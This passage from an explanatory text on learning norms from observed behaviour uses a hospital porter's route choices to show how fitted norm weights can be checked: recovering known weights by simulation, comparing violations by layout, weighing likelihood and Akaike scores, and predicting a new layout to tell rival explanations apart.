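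In the grid result, the formulas predicted behaviour well even though the demonstrator had no norms at all, so a good fit does not prove that a demonstrator has the norms in the model. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this and appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating something as if it had beliefs and aims because this predicts what it will do.

### Recovering known weights

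Before trusting fitted weights, the observer should check that the method works when the assumption is true. This means choosing weights, simulating a demonstrator who has them, and fitting the simulated record. Merker and colleagues evaluated their method this way.

Ten journeys in each layout are often too few to estimate the porter's weights. Many records of that size were simulated, assuming that the fitted weights are true and that the porter never uses the private ward. In 35 per cent of them, the porter never crosses the wet floor in layout 2, so no finite weights maximise the likelihood. In another 18 per cent, the porter crosses it at least as often in layout 2 as in layout 1, and the best weight on delay is zero. Fewer than half the records give a finite, positive estimate for both weights. With a hundred journeys in each layout, one of these failures would occur in fewer than one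 record in a thousand.

The observer can simulate demonstrators who break the assumption, such as one who dislikes walking, and fit the usual model to their journeys. This shows which failures would distort the weights most in a particular building.

### Comparing violations norm by norm

The next check is whether the fitted model predicts the right amount of violation for each norm. If the observer fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, the expected totals will equal the observed ones, so comparing totals cannot reveal an error. The observer has to compare predicted and observed violations within parts of the record, divided in a way the fitting did not use, such as by layout, by time of day or into early and late journeys.

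Even dividing the porter's journeys by layout cannot test the weights, because they fit both layouts exactly. But it can test the noisy order P, W, D, which predicts two slips onto the wet floor in every ten journeys.

| | Wet steps, predicted | Wet steps, observed | Overdue steps, predicted | Overdue steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 6 | 9 | 32 | 28 |
| Layout 2 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 18 |

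The errors are in the direction we would expect if the porter weighs the length of the detour, but they are small. A porter who crosses the wet floor by mistake on a fifth of journeys would cross it at least three times in ten journeys about 32 per cent of the time, and at most once about 38 per cent of the time.

The overall fit does not settle the matter either. The log-likelihood is −9.36 for the weights and −10.01 for the noisy order, so the record is only 1.9 times as probable under the weights. Akaike's criterion, a common way to account for how many numbers each model fits, subtracts 1 for each. The weights model fits two and the noisy order fits one, its error rate, so the scores become −11.36 and −11.01, which puts the order slightly ahead.

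### Predicting a new conflict

The strongest check is to predict the demonstrator's choice in a conflict not used for fitting. In layout 3, the detour results in 8 overdue steps. The fitted weights give the wet route a penalty of 3.5 and the detour 5.4, so they predict the wet route with probability 0.86. The noisy order ignores the length of the detour and predicts the wet route with probability 0.20.

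A few journeys would separate these predictions. If the porter took the wet route on four of five journeys, the result would be about 59 times as probable under the weights as under the noisy order. If the porter took the detour on four of five, it would be about 280 times as probable under the noisy order.

A run of detours would be evidence against these particular weights but not against weights in general. If the porter took ten detours in layout 3 and the observer refitted the models to all thirty journeys, the best weight on delay would be zero and both models would have the same log-likelihood, −11.78.

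The prediction of 0.86 is also very uncertain. By the same rough approximation used for the standard errors, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to over 0.99. The chance that the porter's true weights favour the wet route in layout 3 is only about 73 per cent. Before watching the new journeys, the observer should write down the whole range, not just the best prediction.

Some explanations lead to the same predictions even in layout 3, so separating them requires other changes to the porter's situation. The table gives the probability that the porter takes the wet route under four explanations that fit the original record about equally well. These probabilities hold if the porter never uses the private ward and chooses evenly between routes that seem equally good.

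| Explanation | Layout 3 | Layout 1, patient not due for an hour | Layout 1, clear warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs wet floors against delay | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Dislikes walking and hardly minds delay | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Follows P, W, D with random slips | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Follows P, W, D but misses some wet floors | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

No single test separates all four explanations. Layout 3 is the best place to start, because it shows whether the length of the detour matters to the porter. If it does, the observer should next watch journeys without a deadline to find out whether the porter is avoiding delay or walking. If it doesn't, the warning sign is the more useful next test.
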